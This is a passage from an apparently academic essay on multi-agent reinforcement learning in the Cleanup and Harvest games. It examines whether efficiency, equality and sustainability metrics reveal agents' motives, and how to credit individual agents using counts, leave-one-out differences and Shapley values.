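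Agents can also share the roles over time. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues found that both people and their reputation-seeking artificial agents solved Cleanup by taking turns, although the game also allowed territorial solutions. Turn-taking spreads the work of cleaning, and it can reflect a sense of fairness or an expectation that the next player will go to the river in turn. Gallego's rotating program produces a similar pattern without a sense of fairness or any expectation about the next player.

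### Training on the team's reward

Another way to remove the conflict is to give every agent the team's total reward. An agent that cleans then receives the same reward as every other agent, and the agents only have to learn which combination of roles works best.

A shared reward, however, contains little information about what each agent contributed. Suppose seven agents each eat one apple every five steps, so the team collects 14 apples in ten steps. If one agent stops eating and nothing else changes, its shared reward falls from 14 to 12, a drop it may not be able to tell from ordinary variation. With individual rewards, its reward would fall from 2 to 0. Cleaning is even harder to learn, because the extra apples appear later and somewhere else. An agent can therefore settle into doing very little, which is the lazy agent problem mentioned earlier.

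One remedy is to share only part of the reward. Guo and colleagues varied how much an apple eaten by another agent counted, relative to one the agent ate itself:

| Weight on another agent's apple | Return in Clean Up | Return in Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (shared team reward) | 970 | 420 |

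In Clean Up, agents that gave others' apples half weight earned over 80% more than agents that gave them full weight. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at half weight, but even quarter weight did better than full weight. In Harvest: Open, full weight gave the highest return, and quarter weight was hardly better than none.

Return in Clean Up does not rank these agents correctly by concern for others, since those with the most other-regarding training reward came fourth out of five. Guo and colleagues suggest that some individual reward helped by making it easier for agents to learn which of their actions mattered. On that account, the difference between returns of 970 and 1,780 comes from how well the agents learned, not from how much their rewards favoured the group.

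In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents into teams and rewarded each agent with a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. In experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup, populations could earn over 30% more when agents' rewards gave some weight to themselves or their teams than when they depended only on the population's average. The researchers identified two such mixtures that also gave high equality.

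Radke and colleagues add that full common interest may not be possible when agents come from different manufacturers or share an environment with people. The same limit applies to self-play and to giving everyone the same program, because all three require someone to control the whole group.

### Is dividing labour well what cooperation is?

One could reply that all this is cooperation in the ordinary sense. When two people row a boat, an example Köster and colleagues take from David Hume, we say they cooperate, and we don't first ask whether either would make a sacrifice for the other. Settling on a rhythm is an achievement, and so is organizing a rota to keep a river clean. A group that can't organize one will go hungry, however kind its members are.

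If "cooperation" means acting together with good results, Gallego's programs cooperate very well, and efficiency is a reasonable measure of how well. But researchers chose Harvest and Cleanup because agents in them can have a reason not to cooperate. A method that removes this reason may be the best way to manage a group, but it doesn't show how the agents would behave if they had that reason again.

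Two rowers both want to cross a river, and neither can get across by resting while the other rows. Rowing well together is evidence that each can keep time and expects the other to do the same, but not that either would row for the other's sake. To learn that, we would have to see whether one of them would help with a crossing that only the other needed to make.

Coordination and concern for others can also fail separately. Selfish agents can keep an orchard productive if they have a good rota for cleaning the river. Well-meaning agents who lack one may all go to the river at once and leave the apples uneaten. An efficiency score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether agents are selfish or care about others.

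## Why the four metrics cannot identify a motive

Time-outs, private incentives and shared programs can each give a group good scores without any agent caring about another. We might hope that a closer reading of the same four numbers would separate such groups from considerate ones. It can't, because we lose information about motive at every step from an agent's goal to its group's score:

1. The metrics depend only on who received reward, when they received it and who was in time-out, so many joint policies (lists of all the agents' policies) have the same values.
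2. Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so knowing the policies would not tell us which reward the agents learned from.
3. A trained agent's goal may differ from its training reward, so knowing the reward would not settle the motive.

### From scores to policies, rewards and goals

If we swap the names of two agents throughout a recorded episode of Cleanup, every sum in the four formulas stays the same, so the scores don't show which of the two cleaned the river. They also leave out most of what an agent chose to do. An agent that walks away from the last apple in a patch earns the same reward, zero, as one that wanders past without noticing it. The record also doesn't show what the agent would have done with other partners or without the threat of a beam.

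Agents with different rewards can make the same choice, so watching them would fill only some of these gaps. Suppose the Harvest patch described earlier has one apple left. The regrowth is worth about 5.9 apples now, or about 0.5 to each of 12 agents that share it equally, while eating the last apple is worth 1. Let w be the weight an agent puts on an apple that another agent eats. Leaving the last apple is then worth about 0.5 + 5.4w to the agent, so it should leave the apple if w is above about 0.09. An agent that values others' apples at a tenth of its own therefore makes the same choice here as one that values them equally. A completely selfish agent will also leave the apple if eating it brings a time-out with a probability above about 10%, assuming that a time-out makes it miss five apples.

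More generally, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied methods that infer a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations. They point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Behaviour can still rule out some rewards. An agent that knows how apples regrow but strips the patch with hundreds of steps to go does not value others' apples as much as its own. But the four metrics are averages for a whole group, and they contain far less information than demonstrations, which show what an agent did in each situation.

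The last step, from reward to goal, is uncertain because training rewards an agent only in the situations it meets. If somebody is always waiting in the orchard during training, an agent that cleans whenever the river is dirty earns the same reward as one that cleans only when somebody will benefit, so training does not favor either policy.

Researchers who build agents with other-regarding rewards have, in effect, tested the first two steps, because we know which rewards those agents were trained on. If we can't recover even the training reward from the metrics, we can hardly use them to infer a goal behind it.

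### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018. They started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money for the sake of fairness. Agent i, which receives reward rᵢ, has the utility

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term is the envy penalty mentioned earlier, for earning less than others. The β term is a matching penalty for earning more, which Hughes and colleagues call guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a reward of 3 and the rest have 1 each, the leader loses 0.1 to guilt and each of the others loses 2.5 to envy.

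The formula was designed for games in which everyone is paid at once. In Harvest, an agent that has just eaten an apple would look richer than everyone else for a single step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running scores instead of rewards:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly the score fades. If γλ were 0.95, an apple would add 1 to an agent's score when eaten and still count for about 0.36 after 20 steps. Its contributions would add up to 20 over time. If β were 0.05 and the apple put the agent ahead of everybody, the total guilt penalty would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, equal to the reward for eating the apple, so even a small β can matter.

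They trained groups of five in both games and compared them with groups that learned only from their own rewards:

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, but most of the group had to have it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents had it | Large improvement, even when one agent in five had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since the others then have more to eat. In the successful groups, two of the five agents consistently cleaned a lot. Envy gave agents a reason to fine those who were ahead, but fining somebody doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the envious agent fined others when they overconsumed, and they learned to hold back. Each fine cancelled the value of 51 apples, so collective return improved much less than the number of apples eaten.

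Hughes and colleagues also offer a simple model of why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c, a defector earns a larger amount d, and a proportion x of a large group cooperates. A defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)x. If guilt costs it β times that gap, defecting stops paying when

β(d − c)x > d − c

which means when x is above 1/β. (This β applies to the whole short run, so it isn't comparable with 0.05 per step.) With β = 2, half the group has to cooperate first. An agent surrounded by defectors has nobody to feel guilty about, because they all earn as much as it does.

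In Harvest, guilt and envy both raised collective return, apple consumption and sustainability, though by different amounts. An observer who saw only these improvements could not tell whether the agents disliked being ahead or being behind. In the groups with one envious agent, the other four learned only from their own rewards, so most of the restraint was coerced.

The improvement also depended on when the penalties arrived. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the benefit disappeared, although the agents' rewards still included the same aversion to inequality. They conclude that the penalties worked as an early warning, helping agents connect an action with harm that would otherwise appear much later. So a better score may be due to the timing of a reward.

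The two kinds of agent did behave differently in three small games that Hughes and colleagues modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the left-hand agent started with all the apples and could send whatever it hadn't yet eaten to the other room. Guilty agents pressed the button more often than selfish ones, although doing so could only reduce what they ate themselves. In another game, the left-hand room had twice as many apples, and the right-hand agent could destroy those its neighbour had not yet collected. Envious agents destroyed them, although they gained no apples by doing so.

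Suppose the rooms in the second game start with 20 and 10 apples, and the poorer agent presses the button when each has eaten 10. The same feeling that kept the orchard alive in Harvest now leads the agent to destroy the remaining 10 apples, which lowers total return from 30 to 20 and raises equality from 0.83 to 1.

A given motive also doesn't reliably produce a given outcome. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven agents with Hughes-style inequity aversion in a version of Harvest with fines. Their average collective return was −1,935, a loss equal to about 38 fines before counting any apples they ate. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, because an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to shoot whoever is ahead. This doesn't refute the 2018 result, since the group was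 larger and the learning algorithm and the agents' view of the map were different. But it would be hard to tell from the two sets of scores that the agents had the same social preference.

Mohamed and colleagues found a different problem in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. When agents were strongly penalised for being ahead, they stopped eating, and in every trial run the group harvested nothing. The researchers then tried agents that estimated the others' rewards from their behaviour and forecast how each would do in future. These groups produced more than groups with the original inequity aversion, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much. Both kinds of agent were averse to inequality, but the successful ones were mainly better at judging who was badly off. When they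 could see only part of the map, their forecasts became misleading and their cooperation collapsed.

### Altruists and unequal shares

Groups of agents with other-regarding rewards can also score poorly on some metrics while doing well on others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the rest. They expressed the division as an angle:

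θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets none and the others get some. An agent's training reward was its own reward minus w times the distance between the actual angle and the agent's target angle. Psychologists call this kind of preference a social value orientation.

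McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in randomly drawn groups of five. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. The average results were:

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: E | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
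| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Judging motives by equality in HarvestPatch would make the selfish agents look fair-minded and the altruists look the greediest. In Cleanup, the selfish agents and the agents that aimed for equal shares both collected almost nothing. Aiming for equal shares gave agents a reason to want any apples shared evenly, but too little reason to clean.

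The altruists were unequal because each was rewarded for a division in which the others ate apples and it did not, and they couldn't all get this at once. Most of the agents supported the group and took little, while a few specialised in eating. *Gossip Agents* later summarised the study as showing that altruistic agents in effect subsidise their self-interested peers. Some agents did subsidise others, but in these populations the peers had exactly the same altruistic target.

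McKee and colleagues describe the eaters as shouldering the "burden" of being selfish, but the formula suggests it may not have been much of a burden. An altruist's own apples still counted in full, and w was 0.2 in HarvestPatch. If the angle is in radians, the largest possible penalty is 0.2 × π/2, or about 0.31 per step. The group collected about 1.55 apples per step, so an agent that ate a third of them gained about 0.52, which is more than the largest penalty. An agent that ate nothing had no penalty and no apples. On this reading, the eaters earned more than the abstainers under the same reward formula, and calling that formula "altruistic" overstates how much selflessness it required.

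A similar split appeared in Cleanup when Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents that gained whenever the others' average outcome rose. This kind of agent was the most productive they tried in the game, at 1,530 apples, but the poorest of the five earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. Although all five had the same benevolent reward, an observer would probably conclude that two generous agents were supporting some selfish ones.

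It's also doubtful that the agents who do the work have learned to care about those who benefit. McKee and colleagues note that in populations with a single shared target, some agents take on the helpful work and keep doing it no matter how radically the group around them changes. That looks more like a fixed role than a response to anyone's needs. In the mixed populations they examined more closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more and spared more last apples, but still behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets called for, so an agent's conduct matched its training reward only roughly.

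### When agents have unequal roles

Equality is also hard to interpret as evidence of motive when agents earn different rewards for the same action. In one Harvest experiment in *Fairness over Equality*, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. If each agent ate 100 apples, the high-reward agents would each earn 150 and the low-reward agents 50, so equality would be 0.75 even though all ten had behaved identically. For equality to reach 1, the low-reward agents would have to eat three times as many apples as the others.

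The inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues penalized the five low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. The five high-reward agents collected the remaining apples and had high sustainability. An observer could easily have mistaken this for five agents making way for the other five.

Agents with the 45° target of McKee and colleagues reacted more aggressively. High-reward and low-reward agents fired the time-out beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. The paper infers that the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent narrows the reward gap. A reward meant to promote fairness gave the low-reward agents an incentive to attack agents that might have been cooperating fully.

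The paper's main remedy is to compare each agent with its own past. An agent's running score e becomes

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

so that 0 is the worst it has done and 1 is the best. An example with two prisoners shows why this may be fairer. One has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays his partner and his partner stays silent, he gets five years and his partner gets three. Going by the sentences alone, the betrayer appears to be the victim. Measured against the range of sentences each could have received, the betrayer has his best outcome and his partner has his worst.

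With this change, together with heavier social obligations for more influential agents and a way of comparing rewards locally, the groups earned more and the difference in time-outs between the two types disappeared. Comparing agents with their own past removes unfair blame for being lucky, but it can also hide that one of them has always been poor. An agent whose running score has never risen above 2 is at 1 on the new scale when it reaches 2, just like an agent at a peak of 20.

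### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues tried to avoid the unequal shares of pure altruists by rewarding agents for the others' returns and for equality at once. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

u = (α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equal returns. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Suppose a pair can produce 200 apples:

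| Division | u with ρ = 1 | u with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 100 | 100 |
| All to the other agent | 140 | 34 |
| All to itself | 60 | 0.5 |

With ρ = 1, the utility is a weighted sum and each agent would most like the other to have everything, so they can't both get what they want. With ρ = 0.2, both prefer to share, so their aims are compatible.

In a difficult version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, Wei and colleagues ran ten trials of each method:

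| Training reward | U | E | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

(E here is the corrected form, with a minimum of 0.)

In all ten trials with selfish agents and all ten with agents rewarded for the pair's average, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode. With two agents, equality (E) is twice the poorer agent's share, so the poorer agent received about 17% of the reward in the selfish pairs and 3% in the pairs trained on the average. An agent rewarded for the average has no reason to care which of the two collects the reward. Anyone who took lower equality as a sign of selfishness would therefore have picked the pairs trained on the average.

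The combined reward clearly did best here, but the test is easy with only two agents. The other agent is the whole rest of the group, so neither can leave the cleaning to a third. In the standard version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in only six of ten trials. In Harvest, where Wei and colleagues trained every method with the same random seed, selfish pairs had the highest equality, at 0.99 against 0.96 for the combined reward. Their only experiment with five agents varied ρ in Harvest. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and an extreme value of −10 helped but did not fully prevent returns from declining during training.

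### When a good outcome is evidence

None of this means that outcomes tell us nothing. How much they tell us depends on how often a group would succeed for other reasons. Suppose that before seeing any results, we think there is a 0.2 probability that a group's motives are prosocial, and that a prosocial group would succeed with probability 0.6. Let q be the probability of success with any other motive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prosocial motive after a success is

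(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + q × 0.8)

If other motives succeed 40% of the time, the probability of a prosocial motive after a success is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, which is only slightly above the prior of 0.2. If they succeed only 5% of the time, it is 0.12 / 0.16, or 0.75. If they succeed 60% of the time, as often as prosocial motives do, success is no evidence either way. If they succeed more often than that, success is evidence against a prosocial motive.

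We can get some idea of q from how selfish agents perform in the same game. In the five-player Cleanup of McKee and colleagues, selfish populations had a mean return of −10, so a return of several hundred makes it unlikely that the agents were learning only from their own apples. In the two-player Cleanup of Wei and colleagues, selfish pairs did about two-thirds as well as pairs rewarded for their average, so a moderately good score there is much weaker evidence. But q has to cover every alternative, including reputation, punishment and a programmed rota. A selfish baseline tests only one alternative, so it will often make q look too low.

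The choice of metric also matters. If success means an equality score above 0.8, the selfish populations in HarvestPatch typically succeeded and the altruistic ones failed, so high equality in that game would be a reason to doubt that the agents had been trained as altruists.

Repeating the test with the same group doesn't necessarily help. Suppose q = 0.4 is an average over groups without prosocial motives, of which 40% have strict enforcement and always succeed, while the rest always fail. A first success still raises the probability of a prosocial motive from 0.2 to 0.27, but it also rules out the groups that always fail. If a prosocial group's chance of success is still 0.6 in each new episode, a second success lowers the probability to 0.072 / 0.392, or about 0.18. An unbroken record is then evidence of enforcement. Ten successful episodes are good evidence that a group is reliable,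 but they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence that its motives are prosocial.

Failure is also weak evidence about motive. With q = 0.4, it lowers the probability of a prosocial motive from 0.2 to 0.14. Prosocial agents may fail because they haven't learned how to clean, or because they misjudged who needed help, as the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues did.

### Do only outcomes matter?

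One could object that motives don't matter, which is reasonable if the participants, rules and penalties will stay the same. A person who depends on a fishery wants the fish to last and the catch to be shared, and may not care whether the other crews hold back out of kindness or fear of a fine. The four metrics, or better versions of them, measure what this person cares about, and it would be a mistake to reject a well-run fishery because its members are selfish.

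The reply is much weaker if we want to predict what happens when something changes. If the beam breaks, a considerate group still has a reason to spare apples, but a coerced group doesn't. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a practical reason to care about motives, because future outcomes can depend on them. Even present outcomes can't be ranked without deciding what we value. In HarvestPatch, the altruistic populations produced a third more than the varied ones but shared the apples far less equally.

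Researchers who report the metrics sometimes treat them as more than outcomes. *Fairness over Equality* introduces peace as a measure of "the degree to which agent policies exhibit defecting behavior". But its formula, like the original one, counts agents in time-out, and the paper sensibly also reports the number of hits by each type of agent. In its experiment with the 45° target, the high-reward agents had the lower peace score because the others were shooting at them. Treating that score as a measure of the high-reward agents' own defecting would attribute the other agents' behavior to them.

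## Attributing group outcomes to individual agents

The four metrics describe a group, so we can't tell from them which members produced a good harvest or ruined one. Attribution assigns each agent a share of the outcome. Like the metrics, it doesn't reveal motives, but it helps us decide whose motives to investigate.

Take three agents in Cleanup. A cleans the river and never eats, while B and C harvest 50 apples each. The returns are 0, 50 and 50, so equality is 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if A had stood in a corner all episode beside a river that stayed clean by itself. Equality correctly shows a gap, but not that the poorest agent made the harvest possible. To see that, we need to know how the group would do without some of its members. Suppose the totals are:

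| Agents taking part | Total apples |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 |
| A and one harvester | 60 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

The second harvester adds only 40 because it competes with the first for the same apples.

### Counting what each agent did

Counting each agent's contributions in the record of an episode is the method that needs the least computation, since it requires no further simulation. Here A did all the cleaning. Counts suit studies of reputation, such as the human experiment by Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, because players can respond only to the contributions they see.

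The number of times agents perform a task can be a poor guide to how much their work helped. In the Clean Up game of *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues report about 110 cleaned tiles for agents trained on the team's reward, 107 for agents that gave others' apples half weight, and 99 for agents with the most altruistic setting. Yet the agents that cleaned most had the lowest return (970, compared with 1,780 and about 1,410). Cleaning one more tile helps little if the river is already clean enough, and it takes time that an agent could spend eating.

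Uneaten apples are hard to attribute to individual agents, because an apple that five agents deliberately spared looks the same as one that nobody reached. We could count the times an agent came within a step of a patch's last apple and turned away, but the count would include agents that hadn't noticed the apple.

Counts of time-outs also don't distinguish hits that help the group from hits that harm it. In one of the Harvest maps in *SocialJax*, the apples grow in two rooms with a single entrance each, and an agent can guard a room by zapping intruders, which may keep the room's apples alive. In an open orchard, zapping a rival may only clear it away from the last apple in a patch.

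The effective number of cleaners, described earlier, is 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²), where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. It is 1 for A, B and C, which means that one agent did all the cleaning. It doesn't identify that agent or show whether the cleaning mattered.

The effective number of cleaners also depends on what counts as cleaning. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents must lighten dark waste in two stages before they can clear it, and Guo and colleagues count only the tiles that an agent clears. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent saw agent D clear 12 tiles, E lighten 11 and C lighten 4. For what it saw, the effective number is 1 if only cleared tiles count and 2.6 if all 27 changes count. The second figure seems fairer, since D probably couldn't have cleared as much without the other two.

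### Leaving one agent out

A more direct way to find out what an agent was worth is to run the game again without it. Let v(S) be the average total when only the agents in S take part, and let N now stand for the whole group. The leave-one-out difference is

Lᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

The group's return falls by 100 − 0 = 100 when A is removed, and by 100 − 60 = 40 when either B or C is removed. The method therefore correctly gives A the highest score, even though A's own return was zero. It needs one set of episodes for the full group and one with each agent removed, so a group of ten needs 11 sets.

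The differences add up to 180, although the group collected only 100 apples, so we can't treat them as shares. Their total is too high when agents depend on one another and too low when agents can replace one another. In *SocialJax*, where the river needs three cleaners, three agents that do nothing but clean each get credit for the whole harvest. If a fourth cleaner joins them, all four get zero credit.

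The other agents may also change their behavior when one agent is removed. In the best efficiency run for Cleanup in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, agent 2 joins the two permanent cleaners, agents 0 and 1, once waste covers more than 5% of the river. If agent 0 stopped working, waste would build up until agent 2 took over some of its work. The leave-one-out difference might then be small, even though agent 0 had been doing about half the cleaning.

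### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to the problem of shares in 1953. Imagine that the agents join the game one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises when it joins. The order makes a difference, so take the average over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
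| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

For n agents, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S have joined before i does.

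*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, lists four properties of Shapley values. The values add up to the group's total, a property called "efficiency" that is unrelated to the metric U. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and an agent that never changes the total gets none. If the total is the sum of two parts, such as apples and fines, each agent's credit is the sum of its credit for each part. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), only Shapley values satisfy all four properties.

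That paper also gives an example of how Shapley values differ from counts. Three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament. Any two of them together have a majority and none has one alone, so all three have the same Shapley value. An agent that cleans only a few tiles could likewise matter as much as one that cleans many, if both must clean to keep the river below the threshold.

Shapley values can also be used to redistribute rewards, as language-model agents do in *Shapley-Coop* (2025) in a two-agent dilemma called Escape Room. In the Cleanup example, B and C would each give A about 26.7 apples, which would raise equality from 0.67 to 0.8 and give even a selfish A a reason to clean. *Shapley-Coop* acknowledges that in longer tasks, agents often can't observe the eventual effects of their contributions. Its agents therefore estimate contributions and bargain over them, so the transfers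 they agree on may reflect their negotiating skill as well as their work.

### The cost of running every group

Computing exact Shapley values requires the total for every possible group of agents, and n agents form 2ⁿ groups. Three agents form 8 groups, ten form 1,024 and twenty form over a million. Each group also has to play many episodes, because the totals vary by chance. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez used 1,000 episodes per group to compute exact values for three predators chasing a prey in *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021). At that rate, ten agents would need about a million episodes.

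Heuillet and colleagues therefore recommend sampling. For each agent, the program picks a random group, plays one episode with the agent and one without it, and records the difference. It repeats this M times and averages the results. For n agents, this takes 2 × M × n episodes, or 20,000 for ten agents with M = 1,000. On a six-core processor, a five-agent version of Harvest took about an hour with M = 100 and ten hours with M = 1,000. They write that the complexity doesn't grow with the number of agents, but by their own formula the number of episodes grows in proportion to it. This is still much slower growth than in the exact calculation, which doubles with each added agent.

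With equally fast predators, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the difference was 8% for the two faster ones and 53% for the slowest. The slowest had a value close to zero, so a small error was a large percentage of it. In the Cleanup example, A adds 0, 60 or 100, each with probability 1/3, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 41. The standard error is therefore about 4 with 100 samples and 1.3 with 1,000, even if every episode with the same agents has the same total.

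The program must also draw the random groups with the right probabilities. If it draws every group with equal probability, the average converges on a different measure, the Banzhaf index. In the example, this gives A 55 and the harvesters 25 each, a total of 105. To get Shapley values, the program should draw a random order of joining and take the agents that come before i. Heuillet and colleagues describe drawing "a random subset of players", which could fit either method.

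*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids estimating the totals of all these groups. Its agents learn Shapley values during training by trying to satisfy the axioms directly, which may make learning more stable. Sampling has an advantage for a group that is already trained, because it needs only the group's policies and a simulator.

### Shapley values in Harvest

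Heuillet and colleagues also applied the method to Harvest, with six agents on a map that started with 159 apples. Five of the agents had nearly equal Shapley values, and the sixth, Agent 5, had a value close to zero. The researchers watched the games and saw Agent 5 wandering without harvesting and sometimes bumping into the edge of the map. When they removed it, the group's total stayed at about 450.

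This result is useful for anyone training such a group because it suggests that five agents would do as well as six. But the nearly equal values of the other five don't support the researchers' conclusion that these agents "are actually cooperating with each other". Five selfish agents could each harvest a separate part of the map and collect 90 apples without affecting one another. The total would be 450, and each agent would have a Shapley value of 90.

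They also calculated Shapley values every 1,000 episodes during training and compared them with efficiency, equality and sustainability. The average Shapley value rose and fell with efficiency, as it must, because the values add up to the group's total. The individual values were more informative. Equality dipped at episode 2,000, when one agent had a much lower value than the rest. The agents' returns in Harvest would probably have shown the same thing, but Shapley values can also be calculated when agents share a single reward and have no separate returns to compare. The researchers found no link with sustainability, because Shapley values don't depend on when agents eat.

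### What would have happened instead

So far, "without A" could mean that A is absent from the map, stands idle, moves at random or harvests greedily, and each choice can give a different estimate of A's contribution. *MACIE* makes the choice explicit by having the agents outside the group follow a baseline policy.

When we assess a cleaner in Cleanup, the choice of baseline often matters little. If we remove the agent or replace it with an idle or greedy one, its cleaning is lost, and a random replacement won't clean much. The choice matters far more in Harvest, where an agent contributes by leaving apples unpicked.

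Return to the patch with one apple left, which regrows about 0.06 apples per step as long as nobody eats the last one. Agent X comes to the patch with 500 steps to go, leaves the last apple and walks away. Agent Y then eats the apples that grow back, but always leaves one. The patch yields about 0.06 × 500 = 30 apples. X's credit depends on what we compare it with:

| In place of X | Apples from the patch | Credit to X |
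|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or an idle agent | 30 | 0 |
| A random agent that eats the last apple half the time | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| A greedy agent | 1 | 29 |

An idle agent never eats the last apple in a patch, so comparing agent X with an idle agent gives X no credit for restraint. Comparing X with a greedy agent does credit restraint, but it would give the same full credit to an agent that stood still all episode or hadn't learned to eat. Reporting both comparisons is safer, because the idle baseline shows what an agent added by harvesting and the greedy baseline shows what it saved by harvesting less than it could have.

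An agent's value can change greatly depending on which agent it is compared with. In the experiment by Heuillet and colleagues, Agent 5's value was close to zero because the researchers compared it with an idle agent, which it closely resembled. Its value might have been large and positive if they had compared it with a greedy agent that stripped patches, although Agent 5 probably spared the apples through incompetence.

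Heuillet and colleagues tested three baselines for substitute agents: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the actions of a randomly chosen trained agent. In Harvest, doing nothing gave much higher Shapley values than the two active baselines, with an average gap of 73.1, compared with 20.5 between the two active baselines. The researchers attribute this to active substitutes hitting walls and destroying patches, which lowers the totals, and they recommend doing nothing as the most faithful baseline.

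I doubt this explanation. With any baseline, Shapley values should add up to the trained group's total minus the total for a group made up entirely of substitutes. Very damaging substitutes would have a low total, which would raise the trained agents' average credit. The values are more likely lower because the active substitutes also collected apples. With a total of about 450, the average value against idle agents is 75 for six agents or 90 for five, and a gap of 73 is most of that. Agents making more or less arbitrary moves would then have collected most of what the trained agents did. That would be surprising in most games, but Perolat and colleagues had already found that random agents do well in Harvest.

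The Schelling diagrams in *SocialJax* are close to a greedy baseline, because their defectors had learned to strip patches. One defector was enough to ruin the harvest in the open orchard. On the map with two closed rooms it took more than one, because a selfish agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. A cooperator that leaves apples standing would therefore get much more credit on the open map than on the closed one for the same restraint.

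### Credit for removing other agents

An agent can also get credit for saving apples by stopping others from eating them. Take the dense patch of 20 tiles described earlier, which can feed one agent that eats an apple every step but not two. Y and Z both eat as fast as they can. X never eats, but whenever both of the others are in the patch, it keeps one of them in time-out. The totals over 1,000 steps are roughly:

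| Agents taking part | Total apples |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 1,000 |
| Y or Z, with or without X | 1,000 |
| Y and Z without X | 40 |
| X alone | 0 |

X adds 960 apples if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and none otherwise, so its Shapley value is 320. Y and Z have 340 each, so an agent that only fires at the others gets almost as much credit as each agent that eats. The leave-one-out differences are more extreme. They are 960 for X and zero for both harvesters, since either harvester could collect all the apples without the other.

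X has this value only because Y and Z are greedy. If each of them ate an apple every second step, the patch would feed both, and they would collect 1,000 apples without X. X would then cut the total to 500 by keeping one of them in time-out, so its leave-one-out difference would be −500. X follows the same policy in both cases, so its credit depends as much on how Y and Z behave as on its own behaviour.

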